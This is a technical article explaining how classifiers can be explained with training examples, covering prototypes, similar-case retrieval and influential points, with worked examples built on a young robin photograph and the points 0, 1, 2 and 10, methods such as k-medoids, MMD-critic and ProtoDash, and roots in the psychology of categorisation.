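# Explaining Classifiers with Training Examples: Prototypes, Similar Cases and Influential Points

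## Three questions that training examples can answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, or photographs of birds into species. Most classifiers learn from training data, which consists of items that people have already labelled, and they return a class without a reason. One way to explain a classifier is to show some of those items next to its prediction. The items may be typical members of a class, past cases that resemble the new one, or the items that most influenced the prediction. Researchers often call all of these "example-based explanation", but different calculations find them and can select very different items.

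### A classifier and its training data

Suppose a classifier trained on thousands of labelled bird photographs is given a photograph of a young American robin on a lawn. Young robins have spots on their breasts, which are plain brick-red in adults, and the spots make them look rather like wood thrushes. The classifier gives a probability of 0.70 to "American robin", 0.25 to "wood thrush" and 0.05 to other species.

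Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write such a model as two steps, $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. The first step, $f$, turns the image $x$, a grid of pixel values, into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers called the image's embedding. The second step, $g$, turns the embedding into a score for each species. Nobody chooses what each number in an embedding stands for, but two photographs with nearby embeddings will usually get similar scores, so the distance between embeddings roughly measures how alike two images are for the model.

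Both steps depend on adjustable numbers, the weights, written together as $\theta$. Training sets them by means of a loss, a formula $\ell(z, \theta)$ that measures how badly the model does on one labelled item $z$. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the young robin that is $-\ln 0.70$, or about 0.36; at a probability of 0.99 it would be 0.01. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all $n$ training points small:

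$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To reduce the loss, each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and training repeats this many thousands of times.

A training photograph affects the finished neural network only through the changes its gradients made to the weights. Deleting every photograph after training would leave the predictions the same. (A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, keeps its training data and classifies each new item by the most common label among the closest stored items.) Anyone who uses a training photograph to explain a neural network's prediction therefore has to say what connects the two.

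### Typical, similar and influential

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes the kinds of example by where they lie relative to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Prototypes lie in a dense region of their class, similar examples lie closest to the case being explained, and influential examples change the shape of the boundary.

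*What is typical of this class?* For "American robin", a selection method might return a photo of an adult in profile on short grass, with its brick-red breast showing. This photo is a prototype, a training point that stands for many others of its class. The method would return the same photo whichever robin the user had photographed. The choice may not depend on the classifier either, since most methods choose prototypes from the data alone, as Poché and colleagues note. The adult is a poor representative of the spotted young robins in the training set, so photos of them are candidates for what the literature calls criticisms.

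*Which past cases resemble this one?* The answer might be another spotted young robin in a similar pose, found by searching for the nearest embedding. Such a case is called an exemplar. It depends on the photograph under study and, if the search uses embeddings, on the model. It need not have influenced the prediction. If the training set holds forty nearly identical pictures of young robins, deleting the closest one and retraining would barely change the result, because the other thirty-nine remain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which retrieves training text in this way for language models, includes the caveat "Similarity not causation". The model represents the retrieved items similarly to its output, but the paper does not claim that they influenced it.

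*Which training points made the model answer as it did?* The 2025 paper *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* frames this as how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example. The direct test is to remove one training point, retrain, and measure the difference, which is called the leave-one-out effect. Suppose a volunteer labelled a photograph of a wood thrush, taken in dark woodland, "American robin". The label conflicts with those of all the other thrushes, so the loss on that photograph stays high, and its gradients keep pushing the model to associate spotted breasts with "robin". Retraining without the photograph lowers the model's predicted probability of "robin" for the young robin from 0.70 to 0.58 and raises its loss on that bird from 0.36 to 0.54. The photograph is an influential point, though it is neither typical of robins nor the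 closest match to the young robin, and the model's correct prediction depends partly on the photograph's wrong label.

The training points that most influence a prediction may or may not resemble the case being explained. *AIDE* (2024), a paper on choosing which examples to show, points out that influence doesn't take similarity into account, and that outliers and mislabelled points can influence many cases just because they are unusual. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) offers a small amount of direct evidence, which is mixed. On Folktables, a set of American census records, the most influential training points for two test cases did resemble those cases, and the helpful ones tended to share their label. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the same two training sentences were the most influential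 for almost every test sentence. The search covered only a subset of the training data, so it may have missed more influential points, but the same two sentences are very unlikely to be the most similar to almost every test sentence.

"Influential" also needs more specification than "similar" or "typical". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a question about influence is incomplete unless it specifies what to measure (such as the loss or the raw score for a class), what to do to the training point (remove it or give it more weight), and how the model then adjusts. They tested this on small images of clothing, using a model simple enough to have a single best setting of its weights, so that they could compute exact answers. Switching from the loss to the raw class score substantially changed the ranking of training points. The ranking from one gradient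 step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from letting the model settle fully after a tiny reweighting. These differences are not errors, because the rankings answer different questions.

The same paper has a neat result on how similarity and influence relate. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, and keep the embeddings fixed. Take a single output computed as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and make one small step of size $\eta$ that raises this output on training photograph $x_k$, whatever its label. The output on the test photograph $q$ then changes by exactly

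$$\eta \,\langle \phi(q), \phi(x_k) \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two embeddings entry by entry and add up the products. That is a standard similarity score. Similarity is thus the influence of an artificial update that ignores labels. A similarity search would give the mislabelled thrush the same score if its label were right, which is why such a search alone cannot single it out.

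### Kinds of explanation, and two ways to judge them

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Wan and colleagues add a semi-local kind, which describes what a class of inputs has in common. The look-alike youngster is a local explanation. A set of prototypes for every species is usually a global one. Influence can provide either, because we can look for the training points that most affected a single prediction or the model in general.

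A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to an existing model. Other classifiers build the explanation into the decision, such as one that scores a photograph of a bird by comparing patches of it with stored patches of training images. All three robin pictures above are post-hoc explanations.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. (Poché and colleagues instead call an example "plausible" when it is realistic, as any real training item is.) Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, report a similar, older contrast between transparency, meaning how a system reached its answer, and justification, meaning why the answer is a good one.

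The similar-looking young bird is a plausible explanation because a viewer can see spots on both birds. But if the embedding mostly encodes the lawn, the viewer has drawn the wrong lesson from a correctly retrieved picture. In a simpler example from Poché and colleagues, a person shown two things that are both red and round may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. The mislabelled thrush is faithful, in the sense that removing it from the training data shifts the prediction, but most people would find it baffling as a reason for calling this bird a robin.

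### Where the ideas came from

The question about influence comes from statisticians, who wanted to know how much a fitted model depended on individual observations. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training point without retraining, date from the robust statistics of the early 1970s; *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* credits Hampel's 1974 work. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017.

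The terms "prototype" and "exemplar" come from psychology. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Eleanor Rosch defined prototypes as the clearest cases of a category, as judged by people. People agree closely on which cases are clearest, even when they disagree about the category's boundaries. English speakers can call a penguin "technically a bird", but the phrase sounds odd for a robin because a robin is a clear case. Rosch and Mervis found that more typical members of a category share more attributes with its other members and fewer with members of contrasting categories.

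A natural inference is that people carry a summary of each category in their heads and compare new things with it. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed instead that people classify by recalling individual cases. In their theory the probability of putting item $i$ in category $A$ is its summed similarity to the stored members of $A$, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored:

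$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} s(i,k)}{\sum_{k} s(i,k)}.$$

The similarity $s(i,k)$ is the product of one factor per feature, each between 0 and 1, so one large difference can outweigh many matches. For example, people don't classify a mannequin as human, even though it resembles one in most respects.

Their second experiment tested this against theories that simply add up evidence from separate features. People learned to sort shapes with four two-valued features, written here as strings of 1s and 0s. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111, and 1110 is nearer to it than 1010, so an additive theory predicts that people will do at least as well on 1110 as on 1010. But 1010 is one feature away from two members of A and no members of B, while 1110 is one feature away from one member of A and two of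 B. If each mismatch contributes a factor of one half, the formula gives 0.72 for 1010 and 0.65 for 1110. People were more accurate on 1010.

Robert Nosofsky developed the idea into the generalized context model. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, similarity falls exponentially with distance, $s = e^{-d}$. If $d$ is a sum of differences on separate features, this gives Medin and Schaffer's product rule, since the exponential of a sum is a product. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky then predicted how people would sort 16 stimuli in four tasks. The close fit depended on letting attention change which stimuli counted as similar from task to task.

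Researchers still disagree about whether people categorize things using prototypes or exemplars. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) found signs of both in different brain regions while people learned a single task, but only the prototype representations remained at the final test. Research described in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* (2024) suggests that people rely on prototypes when a category's members lie close to its centre and on exemplars when they are more scattered. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) fit the results of classic experiments, including Medin and Schaffer's, as well or better with a third theory, in which people build a hierarchy of concepts that carry as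 much information as possible about the features of things.

Advocates of example-based explanation often rely on this psychology. Rosch wrote that prototypes "do not constitute any particular processing model for categories", but Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, for instance, attribute to her the view that people classify objects by comparing them with a "mental centroid". Even a settled theory of human categories would be about the person reading the explanation. It might help predict which examples people find natural, which bears on plausibility, but it could not establish that a network used the displayed picture to reach the label "robin".

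Engineers also arrived at similar cases through case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Such a program can show the old case as its reason because it used that case to reach its answer. In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed using the retrieval step to explain a model that does not reason from cases, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They would compare the network's hidden-layer activity for a new patient (in effect an embedding) with its activity for every training patient, and show the closest. The paper did not report detailed results or trials with users. In the same year, a Korean group led by Shin and Park published a related method that took a weight for each input feature from a neural network and used the weights to find similar cases.

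Keane and Kenny later searched for systems that explain a neural network by pairing it with case retrieval. Starting from 1,102 search results, they found 34 papers describing 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested with users whether the cases made a model easier to interpret.

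## Selecting prototypes that summarise a class or a dataset

Summarising the class "American robin" may mean picking five typical photographs out of 5,000. There are about 26 quadrillion ways to do that, so a selection method needs a definition of a good summary and a way to find one without checking every combination. The main methods all start from distances or similarities between training points, but they define a good summary differently. A dataset of four numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 10, is enough to show the differences, because it has three points close together and an outlier.

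### Points close to everything else

The familiar k-means method represents a group of points by its average, and the average of a thousand robin photographs is a brown blur. The k-medoids method uses a medoid instead, which *K-Models* (2026) defines as the data point with the smallest total distance to the other points in its cluster. A medoid is always a real photograph, and finding one requires only a distance $d$ between pairs of items. For a set $P$ of $k$ medoids, the quantity to minimise is

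$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in P} d(x_i, p),$$

which counts each point's distance to its nearest medoid and ignores the rest. To get prototypes for a classifier, one can run the method on each class in turn.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large dataset. The usual shortcut is Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM). As *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) describes it, PAM picks an initial set greedily, swaps one medoid for another point whenever that lowers the total, and stops when no swap helps. The final set may still not be the best, since improving it could require two swaps at once.

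Most of the computation goes into evaluating swaps. When a swap removes a medoid, each of its points moves to the new medoid or to its second-nearest medoid, whichever is closer, so the program stores every point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest medoids. *OneBatchPAM* (2025) saves time by adding up the changes in distance over a batch of $m$ points instead of all $n$. Every training point can still become a medoid, but the method needs only $nm$ distances instead of $n^2$.

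For the points 0, 1, 2 and 10, the total distance to the other points is 13 from 0, 11 from 1, 11 from 2 and 27 from 10. The outlier at 10 makes 2 as good a medoid as 1, even though 1 is in the middle of the group 0, 1 and 2. With two medoids, the best pair is 1 and 10, and the total distance from each point to its nearest medoid falls to 2.

### Covering a class without covering its neighbours

Because k-medoids handles one class at a time, it can place a robin prototype among the wood thrushes. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted prototypes that also lie away from other classes. They draw a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each candidate prototype and say that the candidate covers the training points inside the ball. A good set of prototypes covers as much of its own class as possible, covers few points of other classes,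 and is small.

They write these aims as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose main variables are whole numbers. Let $\alpha_j^{(l)}$ be 1 if the point $x_j$ is a prototype for class $l$ and 0 if it is not, and let $B(x_j)$ be the ball around $x_j$. The program is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\xi_i + \eta_i) + \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(l)}$$

subject, for every training point $x_i$ with label $y_i$, to

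$$\sum_{j:\, x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(y_i)} \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \sum_{j:\, x_i \in B(x_j)} \; \sum_{l \ne y_i} \alpha_j^{(l)} \le \eta_i, \qquad \xi_i, \eta_i \ge 0.$$

The first constraint raises $\xi_i$ to 1 when no prototype of its own class covers $x_i$. The second sets $\eta_i$ to the number of prototypes of other classes that cover $x_i$. The last term of the objective adds $\lambda$ for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani generally set $\lambda = 1/n$, small enough that it only breaks ties between sets of prototypes that do equally well on coverage.

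This problem splits into one problem per class. If the ball around a robin prototype contains three thrushes, they add three to the objective whichever thrush prototypes are chosen. Making $x_j$ a prototype of class $l$ therefore adds a fixed amount to the objective, equal to $\lambda$ plus the number of points from other classes in its ball. Each class then has its own set-cover problem, which is to choose balls that minimise the sum of these amounts plus the number of class members left uncovered.

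Set cover is NP-hard too. Bien and Tibshirani tried letting the $\alpha$ values be fractions, solving that easier problem and rounding the answer at random. They preferred a greedy method, which needs less computation and puts the prototypes in order. It starts with no prototypes and gives every pair of a point and a class the score

$$\Delta\xi - \Delta\eta - \lambda,$$

where $\Delta\xi$ is the number of class members that the ball would newly cover and $\Delta\eta$ is the number of points from other classes inside it. It adds the pair with the highest score, recalculates, and stops when no score is positive. Exact answers are more realistic now than they were in 2011. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for programs of this kind have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early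 2000s, partly through better hardware.

Bien and Tibshirani tested the greedy method on 7,291 handwritten digits from American ZIP codes, with a distance that allows for differences in slant and thickness. The first prototype was a 1, and its ball covered 986 of the 1,005 training images of 1, along with four images of other digits. The set with the lowest test error contained only seven images of 1 but 493 of the 1,194 images of 0, because people write 0 in more ways. With k-medoids, the user would have had to set those proportions.

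Assigning each test image the class of its nearest prototype gave an error rate of 2.49% with this set, against 3.09% with all the training images as prototypes. But the set contained 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training data, which is far too many for a summary. After the first 458, each new prototype covered only itself. The same thing happens if 0, 1, 2 and 10 form a single class, with a radius of 1.5 and $\lambda = 1/4$. The ball around 1 covers three points and scores 2.75. Then 10 covers only itself and scores 0.75, which is enough to make it a prototype. Any $\lambda$ above 1 would exclude such points, though on the digits a higher $\lambda$ also led to more test errors.

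The number of prototypes can also depend heavily on how the user tunes the radius. On a standard diabetes dataset, Bien and Tibshirani's method kept 12 prototypes and had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 28.9% with all 512 training points. When Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) ran the method on the same data in *Tree Space Prototypes*, it kept all 461 of their training points and had an error rate of 24%. K-medoids had a similar error rate with six prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani used a tuning rule that accepts a slightly higher error for a simpler result, which probably explains why their method kept so many fewer prototypes than it did in the later test.

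Choosing prototypes that avoid other classes can leave parts of a class without one. When Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to protein sequences, some branches of related proteins had no prototype because every candidate there had too many neighbours from the other class. A classifier may well struggle with those cases, and someone who sees only the prototypes would not know they exist.

### Matching the data and finding what the match misses

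Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset, and that people also need criticisms, the points that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections of points differ.

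The MMD relies on a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that gives the similarity of two points. A common choice is $e^{-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by $\gamma$. For $n$ training points and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

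This is small when the prototypes are dense where the data are dense and sparse where the data are sparse. The first term is the same for every choice of prototypes, so minimising the MMD amounts to maximising

$$J(S) = \underbrace{\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{relevance}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{redundancy}}.$$

Relevance is high if the prototypes resemble much of the data, and redundancy is high if they resemble one another. MMD-critic starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the point that gives the highest $J$.

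To find criticisms, it uses the witness function, the average similarity of a point to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j).$$

The value is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic looks for the points with the largest $|f|$ and adds the log-determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix to favour criticisms that differ from one another. Without that term, the criticisms might all be pictures of the same unusual robin. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) drops the absolute value, so its rule favours only points that the prototypes under-represent.

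On the ZIP code digits, nearest-prototype classifiers built with MMD-critic made about as many errors as those built with k-medoids or Bien and Tibshirani's method, or fewer. Kim and colleagues also ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds. Slides by Jitkrittum (2017), also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, reproduce the results, in which the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. A pilot study with a handful of participants suggested that such criticisms help people.

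### The four points worked through

For the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 with $\gamma = 1$, the similarity is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, and $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$ between 0 and 2. The similarity of 10 to any other point is practically zero, at most $e^{-64}$. The possible sets of one or two prototypes score as follows.

| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
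| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| 0 (or 2) | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 0 (or 2) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 0 (or 2) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The first prototype is 1. The witness function is then 0.25 at 10 and −0.02 at 0 and 2, so the criticism is 10. If the user allows two prototypes, the greedy search keeps 1 and adds 10, because another member of the group would largely repeat 1.

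So whether 10 is an exception or a representative depends on a number the user picked. As a prototype, it makes up half of the summary but only a quarter of the data. The witness function rises to 0.16 at 0 and 2, and these two ordinary members of the group are now the candidate criticisms.

The pair 0 and 2, which leaves out the outlier, scores exactly as high as 1 and 10. The greedy search never finds this pair because it cannot drop a point once it has chosen it. K-medoids would prefer 1 and 10, with a total distance of 2, to 0 and 2, with a total of 9. Distance keeps growing as a point moves away, but similarity levels off at zero, so MMD-critic would treat an outlier at 10,000 just like the one at 10.

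Lone outliers also have lower witness values in larger datasets. A point that resembles no other point and has no prototype nearby has a value of $1/n$, which is 0.25 here but 0.0001 among 10,000 points. In the larger dataset, fifty nearly identical photographs with no prototype nearby would each have a value of 0.005. The witness function alone therefore favours groups without a prototype over isolated points, although the log-determinant term can still cause isolated points to be selected. The calculation cannot distinguish a rare but valid case from a data-entry error.

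Greedy search has a well-known guarantee if the objective is monotone, meaning that an extra point never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a point never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If the empty set scores 0, greedy search then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible value. Jitkrittum lists the conditions on the kernel under which $J$ is supposed to qualify. Similarities must not be negative. Every point must have the same similarity $k^*$ to itself, and this must exceed the sum of its similarities to all other points. Finally, no two different points may have a similarity above

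$$\frac{k^*}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}.$$

For four points that limit is 1/85, and the neighbours' 0.37 is far above it. For 1,000 points the limit is about one billionth. With a kernel narrow enough to meet that limit, practically every photograph counts as unlike every other, so there is very little to summarise.

Adding the first prototype can lower the objective even when the kernel meets every condition. If all similarities between different points are zero, a single prototype scores $2/n - 1$, which is below the empty set's score of 0 whenever there are more than two points. The objective is then not monotone, so the guarantee can at best apply among sets that already contain a prototype. For realistic kernels, the support for MMD-critic's greedy search comes from experiments.

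### Giving prototypes different weights

MMD-critic gives each prototype an equal share of the summary, which is why 10 received half. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, learn a weight $w_j$ for each prototype. They require the weights to be at least zero, since a photograph that stands for minus a tenth of the robins would mean nothing to a reader. Let $\mu_j$ be the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data, and $K$ the matrix of similarities between candidates. For a given set $S$, the best weights maximise

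$$l(w) = w^\top \mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top K w,$$

which is the same as minimising the weighted version of the MMD. The value $f(S)$ of the set is this maximum.

Adding a prototype can never reduce $f(S)$, because its weight can stay at zero. The objective is therefore monotone for any symmetric positive definite kernel, and the severe limits on similarity disappear. Submodularity disappears too, since two points can now be worth more together than the sum of their separate gains. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove a weaker property, weak submodularity: for some $\gamma > 0$ (not the kernel's $\gamma$), the separate gains from adding the points of a set $T$ always come to at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the joint gain,

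$$\sum_{i \in T} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big] \ge \gamma\,\big[f(S \cup T) - f(S)\big].$$

Greedy search then reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value, which is about 63% if $\gamma$ is 1 but only about 10% if $\gamma$ is 0.1.

Ordinary greedy search, which the paper calls ProtoGreedy, is slow because it has to find new optimal weights for every remaining candidate before it can choose one. ProtoDash ranks the candidates by the gradient of $l$ instead:

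$$g_j = \mu_j - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest $g_j$ and then recalculates the weights once. Its guarantee is weaker than ProtoGreedy's, with the exponent $\gamma$ multiplied by $3c/4C$, where $c$ and $C$ measure the smallest and largest curvature of $l$. On data from a large retailer, ProtoDash ran more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy and was almost as accurate.

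The gradient is the witness function with learned weights, so MMD-critic treats a point that the current prototypes badly under-represent as a criticism, while ProtoDash makes it the next prototype. On the four points, ProtoDash first picks 1 and gives it a weight of 0.43. The gradient is then 0.25 at 10 and 0.19 at 0 and 2, so ProtoDash picks 10 next, with a weight of 0.25. The outlier is still a prototype, but its lower weight shows that it represents less of the data.

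ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. At the retailer, Gurumoorthy and colleagues looked for regular customers who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. They showed the 100 with the largest weights to experts at the company, who reported that 83 had joined the scheme the following year. In a test on handwritten digits, ProtoDash and K-medoids chose prototypes from a mixed set to represent a target set with a growing share of one digit. K-medoids did slightly better when the target was balanced but much worse when it was skewed, because ProtoDash switched to the common digit. *SPOT* (2021) replaces the MMD with optimal transport, which measures how far the prototypes' weight must move, at minimum, to match the data, and proves that its objective is submodular.

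### Bringing the model into the choice

None of these methods needs a classifier, so prototypes chosen from raw pixels and human labels describe the data, not the model. Prototypes give information about the model only if the selection uses its predicted classes, a distance derived from it, or both.

For a neural network, the obvious distance to use is the one between embeddings. MMD-critic selected its dog pictures using embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so "typical" meant typical in a network's representation of dogs. The purpose was to summarise a dataset, not to explain the network that supplied the embeddings. Explaining a classifier requires the classifier's own embeddings. Even then, the distance counts every entry of the embedding, including any to which the final scoring step gives almost no weight.

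Decision trees offer a distance with a closer link to the prediction. A tree puts an item through a series of questions about its features until it arrives at an endpoint, or leaf, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, use the standard forest distance

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{number of trees in which } x \text{ and } x' \text{ reach the same leaf}}{\text{number of trees}}.$$

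Two patients who share a leaf in 800 of 1,000 trees are at a distance of 0.2. A feature that no tree splits on has no effect on the distance. Each leaf predicts the average label of the training points in it, so the points closest to a new case are the ones whose labels contribute most often to its prediction. In boosted trees, where each tree adds a correction to the earlier ones, some trees affect the prediction much more than others. Tan and colleagues therefore weight each tree by the variance of its contribution.

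They then solve k-medoids greedily, adding each new prototype to whichever class benefits most. On images of the digits 4 and 9, the prototypes chosen using forest distance included a hooked 9 and a closed 4, which were absent from those chosen using ordinary pixel distance. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) also found that forest distances gave more accurate nearest-prototype classifiers than ordinary distance, with one exception, again on 4s and 9s. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler's original random-forest software. *RFX-Fuse* (2026) recounts that Breiman and Cutler found the case with the most neighbours of its own class, then took the median of each feature over those neighbours, so the resulting prototype may have a combination of values that no real case has.

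Tan and colleagues have the user choose the number of prototypes. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) adds prototypes until the gains from the last two differ by less than a set fraction, normally 5%. On breast cancer data, seven prototypes gave a nearest-prototype classifier 92% accuracy, against 93% for the forest. On the Compass dataset, the rule did not produce a usable summary. Its 23 prototypes gave 32% accuracy, against 66% for the forest, and the earlier methods did no better.

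Accuracy is a poor test of whether the prototypes imitate the forest, though Karolczak and Stefanowski treat these scores as evidence that they do. On the diabetes data, both the forest and five prototypes scored 73%. Two classifiers with that accuracy could disagree on as many as 54% of cases, if they were never wrong on the same case. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* found that nearest-prototype classifiers sometimes beat the forest, which is only possible if they sometimes disagree with it. A direct test would count how often the nearest prototype's class matches the forest's prediction.

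A prototype close to a case in the model's terms still leaves the reader to guess which features they share. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, use a separate method to score how much each feature mattered to the model for the case and for its nearest prototype, then highlight the features that score highly for both. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, these were size, sweetness and ripeness, out of seven features. They also add the shared importance to the k-medoids objective:

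$$\sum_i \min_{p \in P} \big(d(x_i, p) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{fi}(x_i, p)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{fi}$ sums the shared importance over all features. The aim is a set of prototypes that rely on different features. Because the method minimises this sum, a positive $\beta$ treats shared importance as a cost, which seems to work against the overlap that the highlighting needs. On six datasets the change kept or improved the prototypes' ability to reproduce the model's predictions.

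The highlighted features are only as faithful as the importance scores behind them. The forest also does not compare a new apple with the prototypes when classifying it, so a different selection method or a different $k$ would change the prototypes without changing any of the forest's predictions.

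## Retrieving past cases that resemble the one being explained

Finding similar past cases, unlike choosing prototypes, takes a new search for each photograph being explained. A program runs the photograph through the trained network and records the numbers at one layer, which serve as its embedding. It measures the distance between this embedding and the stored embedding of every training photograph, then returns the $k$ closest photographs with their labels. This can be slow on a large dataset, so Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts embeddings into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. The program compares the new photograph only with those in its bucket.

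### The layer and the distance

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) show in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* how much the retrieved neighbours depend on the layer used. They trained a network with 20 convolutional layers on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then looked up the neighbours of one blue car on a white background. In the first three layers, the neighbours shared the car's colours but often not its shape. At layers 7, 9 and 14, they had similar hoods and headlights. Layer 15 returned images from several other classes, and at layers 18 to 20 some neighbours shared little with the car except wheels and the general form of a land vehicle. All of these are correct search results for the same network and car, so users need to know which layer a neighbour came from to interpret it.

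The choice of distance matters even at a fixed layer. Suppose the last layer before the class scores has only two numbers, one for the bird's shape and one for the amount of lawn. The score for "robin" is the first number plus 0.1 times the second. A new photograph has the embedding (2, 3), and we compare it with three training photographs.

| Photograph | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance between contributions |
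|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 6) | 3.61 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance selects A, which has the same amount of lawn as the new photograph. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the numbers, so it selects B, whose numbers are both twice the new photograph's. The distances in the last column are measured after multiplying each number by its weight in the robin score. The lawn then hardly affects the distance, and C is closest. C's robin score of 2.1 is also the closest to the new photograph's 2.3, while A scores 1.3 and B scores 4.6.

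Some methods deliberately choose examples that are not the closest to the case being explained. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method whose neighbours were more typical of the predicted class than the plain nearest neighbours but farther from the case, at an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92.

### Twin systems

A twin system pairs a neural network with a case-based program that has the same training data. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) describe how the network makes the prediction and its twin finds cases to explain it. Feature weights taken from the network usually link the two. Early twins often gave a feature the same weight in every case, even though a feature that matters a great deal for classifying one bird can hardly matter for another.

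Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore search by contributions, as in the last column of the table. When several layers lie between the embedding and the score, no single weight connects a feature to the score, so their method, COLE, estimates the contributions with a technique such as DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output and divides the score among the features. COLE does this for every training item and for the new case, each time for the class that the network predicts, and then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the contributions. *NObSP* (2026) also compares contributions, but by cosine similarity, which would retrieve B in the table's example.

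Kenny and Keane checked how often the class of the retrieved cases matched the network's prediction, a test that studies of prototypes often leave out. For image classifiers, agreement averaged 0.85 with plain embeddings and 0.996 with contributions. For seven tabular datasets, it averaged 0.91 and 0.99, respectively. These figures exclude training items that the network misclassified. Agreement was lower when those items were included, but the ranking of the methods barely changed.

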